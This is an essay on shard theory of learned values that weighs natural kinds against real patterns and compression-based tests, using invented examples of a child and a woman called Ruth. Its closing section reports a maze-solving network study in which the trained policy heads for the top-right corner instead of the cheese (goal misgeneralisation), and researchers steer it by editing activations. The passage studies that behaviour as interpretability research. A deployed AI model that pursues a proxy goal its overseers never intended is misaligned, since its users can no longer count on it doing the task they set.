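It is less clear that the shard has a mechanism that keeps it together, as Boyd's account requires. While a child still gets sweet juice, each success strengthens remembering, searching and grabbing together, so reward can be that mechanism. But an artificial network's weights stop changing when training ends, and if someone then damaged one part of a shard, nothing would repair it. A realist might reply that a shared origin is enough, as it arguably is for a species whose last few members live in separate zoos.

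### Why a sunflower shard may not exist

A claim that someone has a certain shard can be false, because a shard requires a history. Pope and Turner give the example of a man who always walks on the far side of the street from a garden of sunflowers. A friend explains this by a sunflower shard. That explanation requires past rewards that would have taught the man to avoid sunflowers, and few people have had any. If he crosses the street because of a dog in the garden, he has no sunflower shard, even though the friend's theory fits his route.

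Doctors made a comparable mistake about hysteria. Franklin-Hall recounts that they once believed childlessness caused a distinctive set of symptoms in women, including delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath. Childlessness doesn't cause such a set of symptoms, and doctors have dropped the category.

The sunflower example counts against the idea that "shard" is only a manner of speaking, because if it were, attributing a shard to the man couldn't be a mistake about his past. But the example doesn't favour natural kinds over real patterns, because both views allow that a proposed shard may not exist, and it doesn't show that existing shards have only one correct set of boundaries.

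The comparison with descent is also limited because a tiger has two parents, whereas thousands of rewards may each have slightly strengthened the same computation. The computation that closes a baby's hand on a juice pouch has probably helped the baby get lollipops too. Whether juice and lollipops belong to one shard or two therefore depends on the similarity cut-off, which Pope and Turner left open.

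### Four rewards and a cut-off

Suppose a child experiences four reinforcement events: juice at home, juice at nursery, a lollipop, and a smile from a grandparent. The smile is the kind of reward CHAI described in the case of the friend. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the two juices score 0.9 with each other, each juice scores 0.6 with the lollipop, and the smile scores 0.3 with each of the other three. These scores are invented to illustrate the problem.

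| Cut-off | Groups | Number of shards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | both juices; lollipop; smile | 3 |
| 0.5 | both juices and lollipop; smile | 2 |
| 0.2 | all four together | 1 |

The choice of cut-off settles the number of shards, as it does with the lakes on a map. At 0.5 there are two shards, and a parent who counts three is wrong. Four events can be divided into groups in 15 ways, but whatever the cut-off, these scores can produce only four of them: the three in the table, and four separate shards if the cut-off is above 0.9. No cut-off, for example, puts nursery juice with the grandparent's smile and leaves out juice at home.

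The number of shards often doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. Anything between 0.6 and 0.9 gives three shards, and anything between 0.3 and 0.6 gives two. These ranges are equally wide, so their widths give no reason to prefer either count. But if the lollipop had scored 0.85 with the juices and the smile only 0.1 with everything, almost any reasonable cut-off would give two shards. That would be the strongest case for realism about shards, because the wide gap in the scores would resemble the gap between 79 protons and 80. Whether the rewards in a real life fall into such clumps is an empirical question that nobody has answered for children.

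In less tidy cases, a cut-off isn't enough to settle which events belong together. Suppose that a smoothie scores 0.6 with both juice and a milkshake, but juice and a milkshake score only 0.4 with each other. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three belong together if each event only has to resemble some other event in its group. If every pair in a group has to meet the cut-off, the smoothie can go with the juice or the milkshake but not both, and the scores give no reason to prefer either.

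The scores depend on what one compares. Juice resembles a lollipop if taste matters most, but juice that the grandparent pours may have more in common with the grandparent's smile if it matters more who was there. A program could avoid this judgement by comparing how each reward changed the weights, but its user would still need a way to measure the difference between two changes.

### Taking the sugar out

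An experiment could give a reason to prefer one cut-off. Suppose the parents and the nursery both switch to unsweetened juice, while the child still gets lollipops. The child should gradually lose interest in the juice. If the child stays as keen on lollipops as before, that favours the division into three shards, which separates juice from lollipops. If interest in lollipops fades too, that favours the division into two.

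If someone took the sugar out of the lollipops as well, the child would probably lose interest in both treats but still try to make the grandparent smile. That would count against putting everything in one shard. It wouldn't show that juice and lollipops belong together, because two separate shards could also weaken at the same time if each lost its own source of reward.

Even the better experiment could have a mixed result, with interest in lollipops falling only a third as much as interest in juice. Someone making a rough forecast of what happens at snack time could ignore an effect that small, but it might matter to a dentist. The child may also learn during the experiment that lollipops are still sweet and juice isn't, which could create the division the experiment was supposed to detect. The experimenter should therefore pay most attention to the first few lollipops after the switch.

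Neuroscientists use similar reasoning about memory. Some patients with brain damage can't remember new facts but can still learn new skills. Because one ability can be disrupted without the other, many conclude that there are two kinds of memory. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Carl Craver sets out this argument and examines a principle it depends on: if two distinct systems underlie what looked like one kind, there are really two kinds.

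The principle would split shards far too finely if applied strictly. A child with an arm in plaster can't grab a pouch but can still look for one and ask for it. Someone could probably also disrupt the searching and leave the grabbing intact. The juice shard would then split into its subshards, and each of those might split in turn. To stop this, a realist has to say which disruptions count.

### Where a mechanism ends

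In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that Boyd's account of natural kinds relies partly on human convention to decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism stops and the next begins.

It is hard to say which mechanism defines a kind because causes and effects don't match one to one. Onishi and Serpico illustrate this with infections. Different original causes can lead to the same illness, as with HIV, while the same original cause can lead to quite different forms of late-stage syphilis. Similarly, one child may reach for juice because it is sweet, and another because her parents beamed whenever she drank it. A nursery worker who only wants to know which children will grab the juice can treat the two alike, but a parent who plans to remove the sugar has to distinguish them, because removing it should deter only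 the first child. Pope and Turner's definition also distinguishes them, because they chose to define shards by their history, though the history didn't require that choice.

Whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends on how much detail we include when we describe them. If we say only that reward strengthens whatever came before it, the same mechanism produces the juice shard and the friendship shard. If we describe every signal in the brain, no two sips of juice involve the same mechanism. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a critical summary of the argument, quotes Craver's view that the right amount of detail depends on "what we want to do with the schema".

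Many things contribute to a child's drinking juice, including the eyes that see the pouch, the muscles of the hand, the parent who bought the juice and the shop that sold it. For Craver, where the mechanism ends depends on which of these are relevant to what we want to predict, explain or control. A neuroscientist would leave out the shop, but a health official who wants children to drink less juice might start there.

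Onishi and Serpico considered whether a looser idea of mechanism would avoid these problems. Khalidi, for example, replaces mechanisms with networks of causes and effects, but someone still has to decide which causes to include and how finely to divide them. Another approach classifies systems by which changes leave their behaviour unaffected, but someone then has to decide which changes count. If every change did, each person might be a separate kind, because people differ in their allergies and in much else.

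Classification can depend on interests without being arbitrary. According to Onishi and Serpico, this dependence leads at most to pluralism, the view that several classifications can be correct, and not to relativism. Whatever their interests, the health official can still be wrong about the shop and the parent about the sugar.

Pluralism can admit too many kinds, though. Even a shard defined as everything that reward strengthened on Tuesdays would suit someone who wanted to know what a child learned on those days, and it has a causal basis, since certain rewards produced it. Onishi and Serpico warn against treating every such category as equally natural, and a pluralist needs some way to rank them.

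### Kinds that serve many inquirers

Franklin-Hall offers a way to rank these candidates as an alternative to realism, which she defines as the claim that at least some facts about which kinds are natural don't depend on us at all, including on our interests and mental abilities. She objects that realism makes it hard to explain how we could know such facts. Philosophers usually learn which kinds are natural by looking at the categories of successful sciences, but scientists choose categories partly to suit what they want to explain. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by ancestry. If natural kinds don't depend on our interests, it would be a great coincidence for categories that do depend on them to match those kinds.

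A realist might answer that scientists with the wrong interests would eventually notice, because their predictions would fail. Franklin-Hall replies that the predictions need not fail. Someone who loves detail could put almost every animal in its own category, and someone who cares only about the broadest trends could use very few categories. Both could succeed by their own standards, so neither would get any warning that their interests were wrong.

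This is a serious problem for a realist who believes in one correct set of kinds. It is less serious for one who believes in many overlapping kinds, because we would need little luck for our categories to match some of them. But accepting more kinds makes it less meaningful to call any one of them natural.

Franklin-Hall also thinks a natural kind must be more than useful. If people cared only about picking out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium, that group would be useful, but she thinks it absurd to call it a natural kind. She proposes that natural kinds are "categorical bottlenecks", categories that work well for us and also for most inquirers whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. Different purposes lead to the same category, as liquid from all parts of a bottle flows to its neck.

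She gives two reasons why the world contains such bottlenecks. First, properties often cluster, so people interested in different properties may still pick out the same group. Second, some things play a part in many different systems. Neurons help explain what both snails and seals do, so biologists with quite different questions need the category. Constellations fail the test because other sailors could have divided the stars differently and navigated just as well.

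By this standard, a grouping of the child's rewards is better the more people it helps. Suppose a parent, a dentist, a nursery worker and a psychologist all want to predict or change what the child does. If the similarity scores had one wide gap, these people could choose very different cut-offs and still get the same shards, which might then be bottlenecks. With the scores in the table, the dentist may want to group juice with lollipops, while the nursery worker may want to separate them. Franklin-Hall calls a kind neutral if it serves either actual inquirers or some group of similar ones, but not both, and the Tuesday shard could at best be neutral.

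She claims that bottlenecks depend much less on our particular interests than categories that only have to be useful to us do, but she doesn't claim that they are fully objective. We decide how different from us an inquirer can be and still count. She also thinks that our values ultimately determine whether to prefer categories that will suit many inquirers, including future ones.

### Modest realists and defenders of real patterns

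A modest realist might accept that kinds have blurred edges and overlap, and that human interests help decide which kinds to study. But this realist would insist that each kind has a mechanism that works as it does regardless of what anyone believes or wants. A defender of real patterns can agree, since whether a pattern passes Dennett's test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion either.

We could test whether the realist and the defender of real patterns disagree about anything by supposing that everyone knows every reward the child has received, everything about the child's brain, and what each possible intervention would do. A strict realist would have to say that there is still a fact about whether the child really has two shards or three. But that fact would make no difference to any prediction, and Franklin-Hall's argument suggests that we could not discover it. A modest realist can deny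 that there is such a fact, but then has very little left to dispute with the defender of real patterns.

Dennett and a Boyd-style realist may still disagree about whether members of a kind must share a cause. Dennett was willing to count two sets of dots as the same pattern even though different processes had made them. A Boyd-style realist would hesitate to put a child who likes sugar and a child who likes her parents' smiles into one kind, however similar their behaviour. This disagreement matters less for shards than for dots, because both sides must look at past rewards before calling anything a shard.

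In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero argues that a kind is natural to the degree that it supports induction, with no further requirement. This view nearly removes the remaining difference between real patterns and natural kinds. Onishi and Serpico would object that it leaves out the belief in a common cause, which is what justifies the inference about the planthopper's gears. A defender of Valero could reply that complex structures found in one insect have usually turned up in others of its species, and that this wider regularity is enough to justify the inference.

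Knowing what caused the habits in the juice shard helps predict how they will change. Suppose the child starts hiding juice pouches under the bed. If the parents know only that the child's juice habits have tended to go together, they can guess that the hiding will stop when the others do. If they also know that sugar produced the other habits but the hiding began as a game with an older brother, they can predict that it will outlast the switch to unsweetened juice. A defender of real patterns therefore has as much reason as a realist to look for the cause.

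## The family shard, a shard made of subshards

In an appendix to the 2022 essay, Turner discusses the family shard, which is much broader than the juice shard. People learn many separate habits in dealing with their relatives, and he calls the family shard "just an abstraction" over these subshards. He doesn't expect most of them to steer towards the same future.

Suppose Ruth phones her brother on his birthday, defends her cousin when anyone criticises him, tidies the flat before her parents visit, and changes the subject when they ask about her job. The phone call leads to more conversation with her relatives, and changing the subject leads to less. No single goal obviously explains all four habits, but most people would group them together as the way Ruth is with her family.

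If the family shard is an abstraction over subshards, we need to know what counts as a subshard. A subshard switches on only in certain contexts, influences decisions and results from past rewards, so it meets the definition of a shard. The theory's developers seem to accept this. One of them explained both "values" and "subshards" as "contextually activated computations which are shaped into existence by past reinforcement", which is almost the definition of a shard. The developer's example was a reluctance to take COVID tests, learned after testing positive and having to isolate alone.

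Subshards can also be much smaller. Pope and Turner describe one that runs a particular motor command whenever the baby's brain predicts that the command will bring a juice pouch into view. Ruth's birthday habit also has small parts. Remembering the date may depend on seeing a calendar, and she looks up her brother's number only once she has the phone in her hand. Each part has its own context, so each could be a shard with parts of its own. The definition gives no reason to stop before we reach single nerve cells, or single units in a network.

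### Three regresses

Philosophers would call this a regress, a series in which every answer raises the same question again. Three worries are easy to confuse here, and only one threatens the theory.

A whole can be real even if its parts have parts. An engine contains a fuel pump and the pump contains valves, but the engine is still real. In an artificial network, the division into subshards also has to end, because the network has a finite number of weights.

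A second worry is that the theory explains an agent by putting smaller agents inside it. Philosophers of mind have long dealt with a similar objection. If we explain how people see by positing a little man, or homunculus, watching a screen inside the head, we still have to explain how the little man sees. Dennett replied that homunculi are harmless as long as each one is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain. We can explain a clever person as a committee of narrow specialists, and each specialist as a committee of simpler ones, until the remaining jobs are so simple that a switch could do them.

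Pope and Turner deny that each shard has its own world model, and one of them told a reader that they had not wanted to suggest "a bunch of homunculi". Another reader doubted that all shards share one world model, citing a proposal by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy. Shadlen and Shohamy suggest that someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar retrieves memories of both, and that separate memory networks have to take turns because few pathways lead to the neurons that add up the evidence. The reader inferred that each memory network is a miniature world model. For instance, a child's memory of licking juice predicts a sweet taste but doesn't predict when adults expect a "thank you". Even if the reader is right, the regress is harmless, because a memory that juice is sweet is far simpler than the child who has it.

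The serious worry is that if a shard's boundary depends only on which subshards belong to it, and theirs depend only on which smaller subshards belong to them, no boundary ever gets settled. Similarly, we can't draw a country's border just from knowing that the country consists of all the land in its provinces, and each province of all the land in its districts. We also need to know where some of the districts end. Going down to the level of single weights doesn't help, because although each weight is clearly distinct from the next, we still don't know which ones to group together.

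The developer who compared a three-layer network to three agents also suggested a way around this problem. In this view, an agent contains a continuous distribution of computations that embody values, and shards are the dense regions, much as towns are the dense regions on a population map. Finding dense regions doesn't require knowing any boundaries beforehand, so there is no regress. But someone still has to decide how dense a region must be to count as a shard, and how to measure the distance between two computations.

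### Ngo's objection to the word "just"

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the word "just" for a different reason. He thought Pope and Turner's description of shards as "just collections of subshards" left out the most interesting question about shards, which is how a collection of simple habits can turn into an agent that pursues goals. He wanted an account of subagents that form in levels, with simple rules of thumb at the bottom and more goal-directed subagents higher up, an old idea that he also found in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Without such an account, he said, shard theory was not even a hypothesis and mostly restated a common assumption among machine learning researchers that a network is a set of rules of thumb.

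Another commentator was less negative but saw a similar gap. Shard theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. How whole agents get from one to the other was already a mystery, and the commentator complained that shard theory "reproduces it in miniature". If so, the theory can't yet use Dennett's reply about homunculi, which requires showing how each level arises from something simpler.

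Turner agreed there was a substantial gap. He told Ngo that he wasn't ignoring the question, had once written about it in some detail, and was outlining a program that would show how an agent made of shards might plan reflectively. He also denied that the theory only restated a common assumption. As he understood it, people who call a network a set of rules of thumb usually imagine many shallow statistical functions side by side, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking rules gradually build intelligence. He added that he had burned out before getting past introductory material, and had turned to experiments because he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards for different situations.

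This answers the charge that shard theorists weren't interested in the question, but it doesn't fill the gap. Ngo proposes a way to fill it in *Value systematization*. An agent may learn to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone with many separate worries about pollution, forests and whales may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Ngo expects agents to trade simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping the values they already have. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much welfare they produce, have gone a long way towards simplicity, whereas people rarely feel any need to find a principle behind their taste in food. Values can also become narrower, as when someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mainly about a few particular friends.

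Ruth may have gone through such a process, so that one general concern for her family now produces all her habits. Or she may have only separate habits, each tied to a particular relative, and their resemblance may be something other people notice. Her past behaviour could be the same in both cases, but we would expect her to behave differently if she discovered a half-sister. A general concern could extend to the half-sister as soon as Ruth learned who she was, but if Ruth had only separate habits, she would have to learn new ones.

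### Eight rules and a shared core

On the real-pattern view, an abstraction can be real if it shortens the description of the agent. Some invented numbers show how this could work for the family shard.

Suppose Ruth has eight family habits, and we write each as a rule in some fixed language. With 20 bits we can pick out one rule from about a million, so listing all eight takes 160 bits. Now suppose all eight apply only when the other person is one of Ruth's relatives. We can state this shared core once, in 12 bits, and then use 8 bits per rule to specify the occasion and what she does.

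| Description of Ruth's habits | Bits for the core | Bits for the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate rules | 0 | 8 × 20 = 160 | 160 |
| Eight rules with a shared core | 12 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 76 |
| A core that the rules don't share | 12 | 8 × 20 = 160 | 172 |

The shared core saves 84 bits. By the same counting as for Dennett's frames, at most one in 2^84 lists of eight rules could be shortened this much. If Ruth's rules had nothing in common, stating a core would only add 12 bits. We should then drop the family shard and say that she has eight unrelated habits.

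A slight resemblance is not enough either. If the core shortened each rule by only one bit, stating it would take 12 bits and save 8. In general, a core of c bits that shortens each of n rules by s bits is worth stating if ns is greater than c.

We can use the same comparison to decide whether a ninth habit belongs to the shard. Ruth's habit of sending flowers to her grandmother takes 8 bits to describe with the core and 20 without it, so it belongs. Watering the plants has nothing to do with relatives, and the core doesn't shorten its description, so it doesn't belong. We can also decide whether to divide a habit further. Describing "find the number and ring it" separately is worthwhile if Ruth does the same when she needs a plumber, but if she does it only on her brother's birthday, the division just makes the description longer. Units in trained networks do split into smaller ones when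 researchers allow more of them, so the length each extra piece adds to the description matters in practice.

This deals with the regress about boundaries. We compare complete descriptions of what Ruth does, with and without a given boundary, so we don't first have to settle where anything larger or smaller ends.

It also makes sense of Turner's remark that subshards mostly steer towards different futures. The core in the example is about when the rules apply and doesn't include a goal. Someone who knows the core can predict that a visit from relatives will change what Ruth does, but can't infer what she wants for her family.

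We should include a common aim in the description only if it shortens the rules by more bits than it takes to state. Suppose it takes 15 bits to state that Ruth wants to keep the family together. If this shortens five of the rules by 2 bits each, the total rises from 76 to 81 bits and we should leave the aim out. If it shortens them by 4 bits each, the total falls to 71, and we have some evidence that those five habits serve a common aim. Ngo wanted to talk about a gradual spectrum from rules of thumb to agents. Reductions of this kind might be one way to measure where a shard lies on that spectrum, though neither he nor Turner has proposed this.

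The savings also depend on which concepts we assume Ruth already has. Ngo points out that whether a value is simple depends on the concepts an agent already uses to understand the world, and that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Ruth's world model presumably already includes the concept of a relative, which she may have learned without any reward. If so, referring to that concept might take only 4 bits instead of 12. Eight separate rules would then take 96 bits, and eight with a shared core would take 68. The family shard would still save 28 bits, but the other 56 bits of the earlier saving would come from Ruth's knowledge of who her relatives are, which isn't part of the shard.

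### Patterns with useless additions

A pattern can shorten a description even if half of the pattern is useless. Suppose someone proposes a "family-and-weather shard" made of the 12-bit core and 12 bits about last Tuesday's weather. With it, Ruth's habits take 24 + 64 = 88 bits, still far fewer than 160. To exclude such patterns, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a condition of indispensability in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. Under this condition, we should accept all the patterns we need to reconstruct the data exactly, and no others.

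That idea is surprisingly hard to turn into a definition, as Suñé and Martínez found in *Real patterns and indispensability* when they examined Ladyman and Ross's. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of some data D, written K(D), is the length of the shortest program that outputs D. The conditional complexity, K(D|P), is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when given P as input. If K(D|P) is smaller than K(D), P carries information about D.

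In Suñé and Martínez's simplified version, Ladyman and Ross count P as real if there is some data set D that meets two conditions:

- P carries information about D.
- There is no Q with K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P). In other words, nothing simpler than P is enough by itself to reproduce all of D.

(Ladyman and Ross actually used logical depth, which measures how many steps it takes to compute something from its shortest program, but the counterexample works either way.)

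The second condition is too weak, because only a pattern that reproduces all the data can make another pattern redundant. To show this, Suñé and Martínez take three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. They join the strings to make A, then join two copies of A to make D. D is 1,200 megabytes long, but a program can output it by storing A and printing it twice, so K(D) is about 600 megabytes. A1 is a genuine pattern in D, because a program that has A1 as an input needs to store only A2 and A3, which take 400 megabytes.

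Now let Q be A1 followed by 200 megabytes of random digits that have nothing to do with D. A program can ignore the random digits and use A1 as before, so K(D|Q) is also about 400 megabytes. Q is no more useful than A1 and twice as long, yet it counts as real under the definition. Q would be redundant only if something simpler than Q could reproduce all of D, but that takes 600 megabytes and Q is only 400.

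We can't fix this by always preferring the shorter of two patterns. The first half of A2 is shorter than A1, but they help with different parts of D. What matters is whether one pattern adds anything once we have the other. Suñé and Martínez therefore call a pattern Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

The equation means that Q doesn't help someone who already has P, and the inequality means that P is simpler. On their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and isn't dispensable for it. Q now fails because, with A1 available, reproducing D takes 400 megabytes whether or not we also have Q, and A1 is simpler. The family-and-weather shard fails for the same reason. Once we have the core, the rules take 64 bits with or without the weather.

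Wholes and parts can both pass this test. A is indispensable because nothing simpler provides all the information about D that A does. A1 is indispensable too, because A is more complex than A1 and so can't make it redundant. A defender of real patterns can therefore accept both the family shard and its subshards as real.

The first half of A1 also passes, and so does its first quarter. Suñé and Martínez may not mind, since they think scientists who found that a long stretch of A occurs twice in D would have learned something valuable. But anyone who wants to count shards needs a stricter test, or half of every subshard will be a shard. Under the definition, any random string is also a real pattern in a data set that consists of two copies of it. Suñé and Martínez respond that the data have to come from actual research, but they leave it to others to work out exactly what that requires.

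### When parts make up a whole

Peter van Inwagen gave the name "Special Composition Question" to the problem of when several things together make up a further thing. Most people think that a person and a table are each objects, but that the two together don't make up a third. Petersen (2018) proposes in *Composition as pattern* that things compose a whole when there is a real pattern to them. He adds that the best compression of the whole scene has to refer to that pattern, which rules out arbitrary halves.

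A short description of a lump of clay wouldn't describe its left half separately, because the same pattern runs through the entire lump, so the left half is not a further object. The clay and the table it sits on don't form a further object either, since describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately. But a pyramid of similar wooden blocks is an object made of smaller objects, because we can describe one block and then list where the others go, much as a programmer writes a subroutine once and calls it many times. Petersen concludes that each part must be simpler than the whole, and the whole simpler than all its parts taken separately. Ruth's family shard meets this standard, since each rule takes 20 bits, the whole takes 76, and the eight rules taken separately take 160.

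Oddly, this means that whether some things form a whole depends on what surrounds them. A chunk in the middle of a lump of clay is not an object, but it becomes one when somebody pulls it out, even if nothing inside it changes. The same would be true of shards. Suppose Ruth also has eight habits towards her friends, and a single 12-bit core, "someone she is close to", would work for all sixteen. With separate cores for family and friends, her habits take 24 + 128 = 152 bits, but with the single core they take 140. The best description then refers to one large shard for people she is close to, and there is no separate family shard.

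The family shard may reappear inside the larger one. Suppose the eight family habits have something extra in common, which takes 6 bits to state and shortens the description of each habit by 3 bits. The total falls from 140 bits to 122, so the best description now includes a family shard within the shard for people she is close to. Whether Ruth has a family shard therefore depends partly on how she treats her friends, but not on anybody's opinion.

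The standard for being a whole is also quite low. Van Inwagen once pushed two quarters together on a table and asked Petersen whether he had just made a new thing. On Petersen's view he had, because describing one coin shortens the description of the other. Petersen admits that this may be a drawback, but considers it a small one, and notes that van Inwagen doesn't believe quarters exist. For Ruth, two rules would be enough for a family shard, since 12 + 16 = 28 bits is less than 40. Anyone who finds this standard too low could require a larger reduction in bits, but would then have to defend a cut-off.

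Petersen limits his proposal to things that occupy a connected region of space at a single moment, and hopes to extend it to scattered objects and to objects with histories. Shards need both extensions, because their computations may be spread over a whole network or brain and have to trace back to similar past rewards. If Ruth had learned half her habits from her parents' praise and the other half from fear of a strict aunt, the habits might still share a core, but it would be doubtful whether they formed one shard.

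### Who sets the costs?

A realist is likely to object that an agent's shards can't depend on the notation, yet whether the family shard exists now depends on how many bits we assign to each part of the description. Someone could design a language that has a 9-bit command for each of Ruth's eight habits. In that language a plain list takes 72 bits, which is less than the 76 bits for the description with a core, so the family shard disappears.

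If mentioning relatives takes c bits, eight separate rules use 8c bits to mention them and the shared description uses only c. Sharing therefore saves 7c bits whatever c is, which comes to 84 bits when c = 12 and 28 bits when c = 4. The family shard would save more if relatives were harder to describe. It disappears in the realist's language only because that language has ready-made commands for the habits we were trying to describe.

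Petersen admits that the general problem is real, since someone can always build the data into the computer, but he gives two replies. One is that a small, general-purpose computer is a more natural standard than one with Ruth's habits built in. The other is to accept that compressibility is relative to a computer, as velocity is relative to a frame of reference. People can still be wrong about what their own brains could compress, just as a driver can be wrong about her speed relative to the road. No general procedure finds the shortest description of any given data, so someone may always come up with a shorter one that doesn't mention the family shard.

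The reply about velocity is enough for a defender of real patterns, who never claimed that the number of shards was independent of every choice. It won't satisfy a strict realist, and with only eight rules the choice of language can matter a great deal. More kinds of evidence would help. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, argues that the Game of Life is a misleading model for science in this respect, because a glider can be identified only by looking at the grid. In science, a real object can be detected in several independent ways. Some physicists who had doubted that atoms exist changed their minds when very different methods produced the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter.

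If Ruth were an artificial network, researchers might find that one set of computations is active whenever a relative is involved, that similar rewards strengthened it, and that weakening it weakens all eight habits. The case for the family shard would then no longer depend on how many bits we assign to a rule. If researchers could instead remove each habit without affecting the others, the saving of 84 bits would be a fact about our description of her behaviour, and it would be fair to call the family shard "just an abstraction".

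Some habits might still have no definite place. Suppose that Ruth lends her brother money, and that this rule takes 8 bits whether we add it to the family shard or to a generosity shard. The bit count then favours neither shard, and an experimenter might find that weakening either one makes her lend less. Ladyman mentions a similar case in chemistry, where a few elements can go in more than one place in the periodic table, depending on which chemical properties one emphasises. A realist about the elements can accept that, because each element still has a definite number of protons. Ruth's habit of lending has no comparable definite property, so a realist about shards has to hope that such cases are rare.

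## The cheese and corner goals of a maze-solving network

Ruth is invented, and nobody could remove a real person's habits one at a time to see what happened to the rest. Researchers can attempt something close to that with an artificial network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to find shards this way in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Turner proposed and supervised the study, partly because he wanted shard theory to be more precise.

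### Cheese in the corner

The network steers a mouse through mazes on a grid of up to 25 by 25 squares. At each step it receives a small colour picture of the maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The network has 3.5 million weights, and another team had trained it for 200 million steps in 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the attempt.

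During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for the cheese and heading for the top right therefore earned much the same rewards, and the training didn't settle which the mouse should do when the cheese was elsewhere. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a network competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, with the idea in 2019 of using a navigation task like this to produce it.

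Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went towards the top-right corner. In certain mazes it reached neither.

To find out what made the difference, they ran the network in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the top-right block and the mouse had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. It was less likely to do so if the cheese was far from the top-right corner, or if it was far from the decision square, either by walking distance or in a straight line. A rule based on these three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing.

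The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters, which is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, which is how a shard should behave. But the effect of straight-line distance is the least secure of their three results. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks, using about 550 mazes for each. Training had confined the cheese to a block that ranged from three by three to fifteen by fifteen across the networks. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when either of the other two distances was greater. Straight-line distance had no effect in three networks and a slight effect in the opposite direction in one.

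### What the corner goal saves

We can apply the compression test to these runs. Listing whether the mouse reached the cheese in each of the 5,239 mazes takes 5,239 bits. The accuracies below come from Mini and colleagues, and the bit counts come from the earlier formula for the length of the corrections.

| Rule for predicting whether the mouse reaches the cheese | Correct | Bits for corrections |
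|---|---|---|
| It always does | 71.4% | 4,520 |
| Walking and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 75.9% | 4,170 |
| The same two distances, plus the cheese's distance from the top-right corner | 82.4% | 3,520 |
| Six distances | 84.1% | 3,310 |

If the mouse's only goal were the cheese, short-sightedness would explain why the distances from the decision square matter, but not why the corner does. Adding the corner saves another 650 bits, far more than it should take to state one more distance and how much it counts.

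When the mouse doesn't go to the cheese, it tends to follow the path towards the top right. A defender of the one-goal view might say that the network is worse at recognising cheese in places where it never saw any during training, but then we might expect the mouse to wander about whenever the network failed to recognise the cheese. The two-goal description comfortably passes the test because it predicts where the mouse goes as well as whether it reaches the cheese.

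The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on bits alone. Using six distances saves a further 210 bits, which may well be more than the number needed to state them. But the six overlap heavily. When Mini and colleagues refitted the rule to different samples of mazes, three of the distances sometimes counted for the cheese and sometimes against it. The researchers therefore didn't treat those three as real influences on the network, even though including them slightly improved the rule's predictions.

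### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze, so there are 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese is.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they track the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it wasn't. The channels therefore affect the mouse mostly by tracking the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

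A second measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in the probabilities of all moves over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other, randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved, but the difference is small. Averaging over all squares may also hide large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

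The most striking experiment changed a single activation. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze and set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, at the point on the map where they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often went there. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct move along the direct route and calculated the geometric mean:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

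Here t is the number of steps, and π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities of the correct moves. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 over all possible targets, and changing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. If every step had these probabilities, the chance of walking ten steps without a mistake would roughly double, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either change, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were also harder to reach. The team's post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, says the technique often works but "isn't effortless".

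### Adding and subtracting goals

The team also tried to change each goal as a whole. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, subtracted those recorded without it, and called the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the mouse moved made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the vector had no effect.

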